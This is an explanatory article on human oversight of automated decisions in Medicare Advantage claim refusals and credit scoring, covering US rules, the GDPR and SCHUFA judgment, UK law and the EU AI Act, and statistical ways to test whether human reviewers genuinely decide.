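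Medicare Advantage plans are private alternatives to Medicare, the federal insurance for older and some disabled people. Since January 2024, federal rules have required these plans to judge medical necessity from the patient's own history, doctors' recommendations and clinical notes. A doctor or other professional with relevant expertise must review any refusal on medical grounds before the plan issues it.

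The agency that runs Medicare said in February 2024 that a plan may use an algorithm to assist with a decision and to predict how long a patient will need care. But the prediction alone can't justify ending that care. The plan has to reassess the patient and find that she no longer meets the coverage criteria.

In December 2023 the NAIC, the national association of state insurance regulators, adopted a model bulletin on insurers' use of AI. It takes effect in a state only if that state's regulator issues it. According to Insurance Thought Leadership's *Why Human Audits of AI Decisions Fail*, the bulletin ties controls to factors including the possible harm to consumers and the extent of human involvement. An examiner may ask for an inventory of an insurer's models, the thresholds it uses in oversight, and records of validation, testing, audits and checks for drift. Twelve states were piloting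 a tool for these examinations in March 2026, and the NAIC expected to adopt it at its autumn meeting.

According to the same article, audits weaken as AI raises output. Its example is an insurer whose weekly decisions rise from 1,000 to 5,000 while the share that people check falls from 10% to 5%. The article is right that checks miss more, since unchecked decisions rise from 900 to 4,750 and more people may receive a wrong refusal. But the sample also grows, from 100 decisions to 250, which makes the insurer's estimate of its error rate more precise.

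### Why a 95% reversal rate can mislead

Insurers and their critics both cite how often refusals are reversed on appeal. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), by the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG), covers requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities at 19 insurers in June 2024. According to PALTmed's summary (2026), the insurers refused 12% of requests, patients and providers appealed 18% of the refusals, and the insurers reversed 95% of the appealed refusals.

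It is tempting to conclude that 95% of the refusals were wrong. Out of 10,000 requests, though, the figures mean this:

- The insurers refused 1,200.
- Patients or providers appealed about 216 of the refusals.
- The insurers reversed about 205 and upheld about 11.
- Nobody appealed the other 984.

Between 17% and 99% of refusals were wrong, depending on how many of those 984 were correct. We can't narrow that range from the appeals. According to the UnitedHealth complaint, 0.2% of patients appealed and 90% of those appeals succeeded, so the share of wrong refusals could be anywhere from 0.2% to nearly 100%. The "90% error rate" often quoted in the press is the share of appeals that succeeded, not the share of refusals that were wrong.

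People who appeal differ from those who don't. They may have stronger cases, better doctors or more energy. Reversal rates can therefore rank insurers in the wrong order, as in this invented example:

| | Insurer A | Insurer B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims refused | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Wrong refusals | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Appeals against wrong refusals | 100 | 80 |
| Appeals against correct refusals | 9 | 120 |
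| Share of appeals that succeed | 92% | 40% |
| Wrong refusals that stand | 900 | 3,920 |

Insurer B looks much better than Insurer A on appeals but wrongly refuses four times as many people. Its letters may be confusing, so that few people realise they have a good case. Each insurer could estimate how many of its refusals are wrong by having an independent doctor decide a random 400 of them again. If the doctor judges them correctly, she should find about 10% wrong at A (give or take 3 percentage points) and 40% at B (give or take 5).

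A successful appeal doesn't prove that the first reviewer made a mistake, because the patient's doctor may have sent a missing scan with the appeal. Cigna says its medical directors would reverse a refusal if an appeal supplied the information to justify the treatment. An insurer should record whether each reversal depended on new information, because a better request form can help prevent missing scans, but careless reading calls for a different reviewer or more time.

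The inspector general reasonably concluded from the very high reversal rate that some patients had initially been refused necessary care, as AMA's *OIG reports blast prior authorization use in Medicare Advantage* reports. *New OIG Findings Underscore Barriers to SNF Care in Medicare Advantage*, from LeadingAge, an association of care providers, notes that naviHealth refused 14% of requests, compared with 11% for insurers' own teams, and that 97% of appeals against refusals by naviHealth and other contractors succeeded. It goes further than the inspector general by treating the 97% as the error rate of the contractors' algorithms. But that figure covers only appealed refusals, and the study was about admission to a facility, whereas nH Predict estimates the length of a stay.

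Reversal rates also vary by type of care. Insurers reversed 36% of appealed refusals for long-term care hospitals and 43% for inpatient rehabilitation, according to the American Hospital Association (AHA). The decision to appeal may also vary by type of care, so these figures don't show that refusals for nursing facilities were worse.

### When a credit score is itself a decision

Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is more general. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A lender can still automate such a decision if doing so is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. If the lender relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention, give their view and contest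 the result.

Lenders often buy a score from a credit agency, which raises the question of whether the lender or the agency decides. In Germany, a person refused a loan asked the agency SCHUFA to explain the score behind the refusal. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but kept the details secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision.

On 7 December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. Otherwise nobody would have to answer for the score, since the lender couldn't explain it and the credit agency, which could, would claim not to have decided anything. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led to refusal.

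The judgment sets no percentage for "strongly", and a lender can't tell how much its staff rely on the score by counting how often they follow it. Staff who refuse 995 of 1,000 applicants with low scores may be following the score automatically, or they may have examined each file and agreed with it. To find out, the lender could give other experienced staff 200 of the same files with the score hidden. If they would lend to 20 of the 200, or 10%, when their colleagues lent to only 0.5%, the score is largely determining who gets credit.

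### The UK: automation with safeguards

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in UK law. A UK lender no longer needs one of the three exceptions to automate most significant decisions. It can rely on almost any of the usual legal grounds for using personal data, as long as it tells the person about the decision and lets them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it.

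The stricter approach still applies to sensitive data, including health data. A UK health insurer would need explicit consent or another narrow justification to let software alone refuse claims, but a bank would not need this to let software refuse a loan based on income and repayment history. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces these rules, says all the Act's data protection provisions are in force.

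These restrictions apply to decisions made without "meaningful human involvement", a phrase now in the statute. When judging whether involvement was meaningful, firms must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. The Act doesn't specify how long a reviewer must spend on a decision or how often the reviewer should disagree with the system.

The ICO's guidance gives the phrase more content. Its earlier wording, which Pinsent Masons' *What meaningful human oversight of AI should look like* quotes, said that reviewers must "weigh up" and "interpret" a recommendation and consider other relevant factors. Their review should be more than a "token gesture". The audit guidance in ICO's *Human review* turns this into things a firm can check:

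- Reviewers have the knowledge, authority and independence to challenge a decision, and a manageable caseload.
- The firm logs each time a reviewer overrides the AI, with the reason.
- A test plan sets out the sampling method, the sample size, the target accuracy and the tolerance for errors.
- The firm can have decisions reviewed again, for instance if one reviewer has gone badly wrong.

The ICO also suggests mystery shopping, in which the firm feeds in misleading information to see whether reviewers' input is meaningful. Firms can meet the regulator's expectations in other ways. A doctor who signs 50 refusals in ten seconds would clearly fail to meet them. It is harder to judge a reviewer who reads every file for five minutes but knows that her manager will question each disagreement.

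### What Article 14 of the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act treats most systems that score people's creditworthiness as high-risk. It does the same for systems that assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance, though the list doesn't mention handling claims. Article 14 requires companies that supply high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to:

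- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse it
- stop the system safely.

A separate article requires the organisation that uses the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

Article 14 generally doesn't require a person to approve each output, except in remote biometric identification, where two people must usually confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. The drafters could have required individual review for credit too, but chose not to. A lender with a good monitoring team could meet Article 14 and still break Article 22 of the GDPR if it refused people automatically without a valid exception.

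These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Article 22 and the *SCHUFA* judgment already apply.

### What monitoring adds to a compulsory review

When the law requires a person to decide, a firm still needs to measure whether that person is actually deciding. Four measures help it do this.

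Time per case is the easiest check to run. A firm can multiply the number of cases each reviewer handled by the shortest credible reading time and compare the result with the hours she worked. At three minutes each, 121,000 refusals would take about 6,000 hours, or 19 doctors working full time for two months. A long time proves less than a short one, because a reviewer can leave a file open without reading it, so it also helps to record which documents she opened.

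Reversal rates by reviewer are more informative if the firm assigns cases at random. The firm can count how often each reviewer overrides the system and how often a later review reverses that reviewer's decisions. Rates based on few cases are misleading. If reviewers override 8% of recommendations on average, a reviewer with 50 cases has only a 1.5% chance of overriding none. But in a team of 20 equally careful reviewers with 50 cases each, there is about a 27% chance that at least one will override none. After 400 cases, a reviewer with no overrides almost certainly works differently from the rest.

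When a second reviewer decides a sample of cases again, blind, as in document disclosure, the results show who is right. Lenders need this check more than most firms because they learn about wrong approvals when borrowers don't repay, but never learn whether the people they refused would have repaid. A bank could also lend small amounts to a few randomly chosen applicants just below the threshold, as banks do when they investigate transactions that fell just short of an alert. If the score comes from a statistical model, the model-risk guidance for banks may already require some of this.

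A reviewer who handles one woman's application can't tell from it whether the system refuses women more often than men. A gap in refusal rates may have a legitimate explanation, so the firm should compare the share of each group's refusals that were wrong. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 10% and 15%, it would need to decide about 690 refusals again in each group. It also needs to know each person's group. Two former Cigna doctors complained that the claims they received didn't even include the patient's race or gender.

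### Does a right to a human decision protect people?

The first reason to have a person decide is that the system lacks some of the relevant facts. A person can notice that a rule makes no sense for a particular patient, such as a rule that pays for a vitamin D test only after someone has documented the deficiency. Testing the system may not reveal this problem. If the answer key comes from the insurer's own coverage rules, a system can score 100% while applying a bad rule.

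Human review also makes refusing claims more expensive. When a refusal cost a few hundred dollars, Cigna paid small claims it might have refused. Ron Howrigon, a former Cigna executive, said that once refusals are cheap, an insurer could be tempted to refuse everything and see who appeals. In one document, Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx refusal. Requiring a doctor to spend real time on every refusal limits mass refusals, even if the doctor judges claims no better than the software.

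The argument against requiring a person is that human decisions are often worse than people imagine. Doctors in a simulation missed two-thirds of the flawed AI drafts they reviewed. The second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal of the vitamin D test. In June 2024, when Medicare Advantage rules already required a professional to review medical refusals, insurers' refusal rates for nursing-facility requests ranged from 0.4% to 23%. Differences between patients may explain some of that range, but it hardly suggests that insurers applied one consistent standard. A firm can test an AI system on thousands of cases, including pairs that differ only in the patient's sex, and a fault it fixes stays fixed until the system changes.

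Alan Muney, who developed PxDx, said that manual review of every refusal would require many more medical directors and add to the cost of medicine. Patients pay for those doctors through their premiums. A right to human review that applies only after an automatic refusal, as in much of UK law, mainly helps those who know about it and have the patience to use it.

California's division of labour answers much of the objection that human review costs too much. Medicare Advantage insurers made nearly 50 million decisions on advance approval in 2023 and refused 3.2 million, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered. At ten minutes each, reviewing them all would take about 4,600 full-time doctors. Reviewing only the refusals would take about 300, plus some time for cases where the doctor disagrees with the software and approves the care. The number of decisions rose to nearly 53 million in 2024, according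 to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post-Acute Care*.

This division also has a person review the decisions where a mistake hurts the patient most. A wrong approval mostly costs the insurer money, so the insurer has every reason to look for those itself. But a doctor who sees only proposed refusals will come to expect refusals, like a lawyer who checks only documents that the software rejected. The insurer can use the same remedy, hiding the software's recommendation and mixing in some claims that the software would have approved. If the doctor refuses many of those too, either she or the software is applying the wrong standard, and someone should find out which before the insurer sends more refusal letters.
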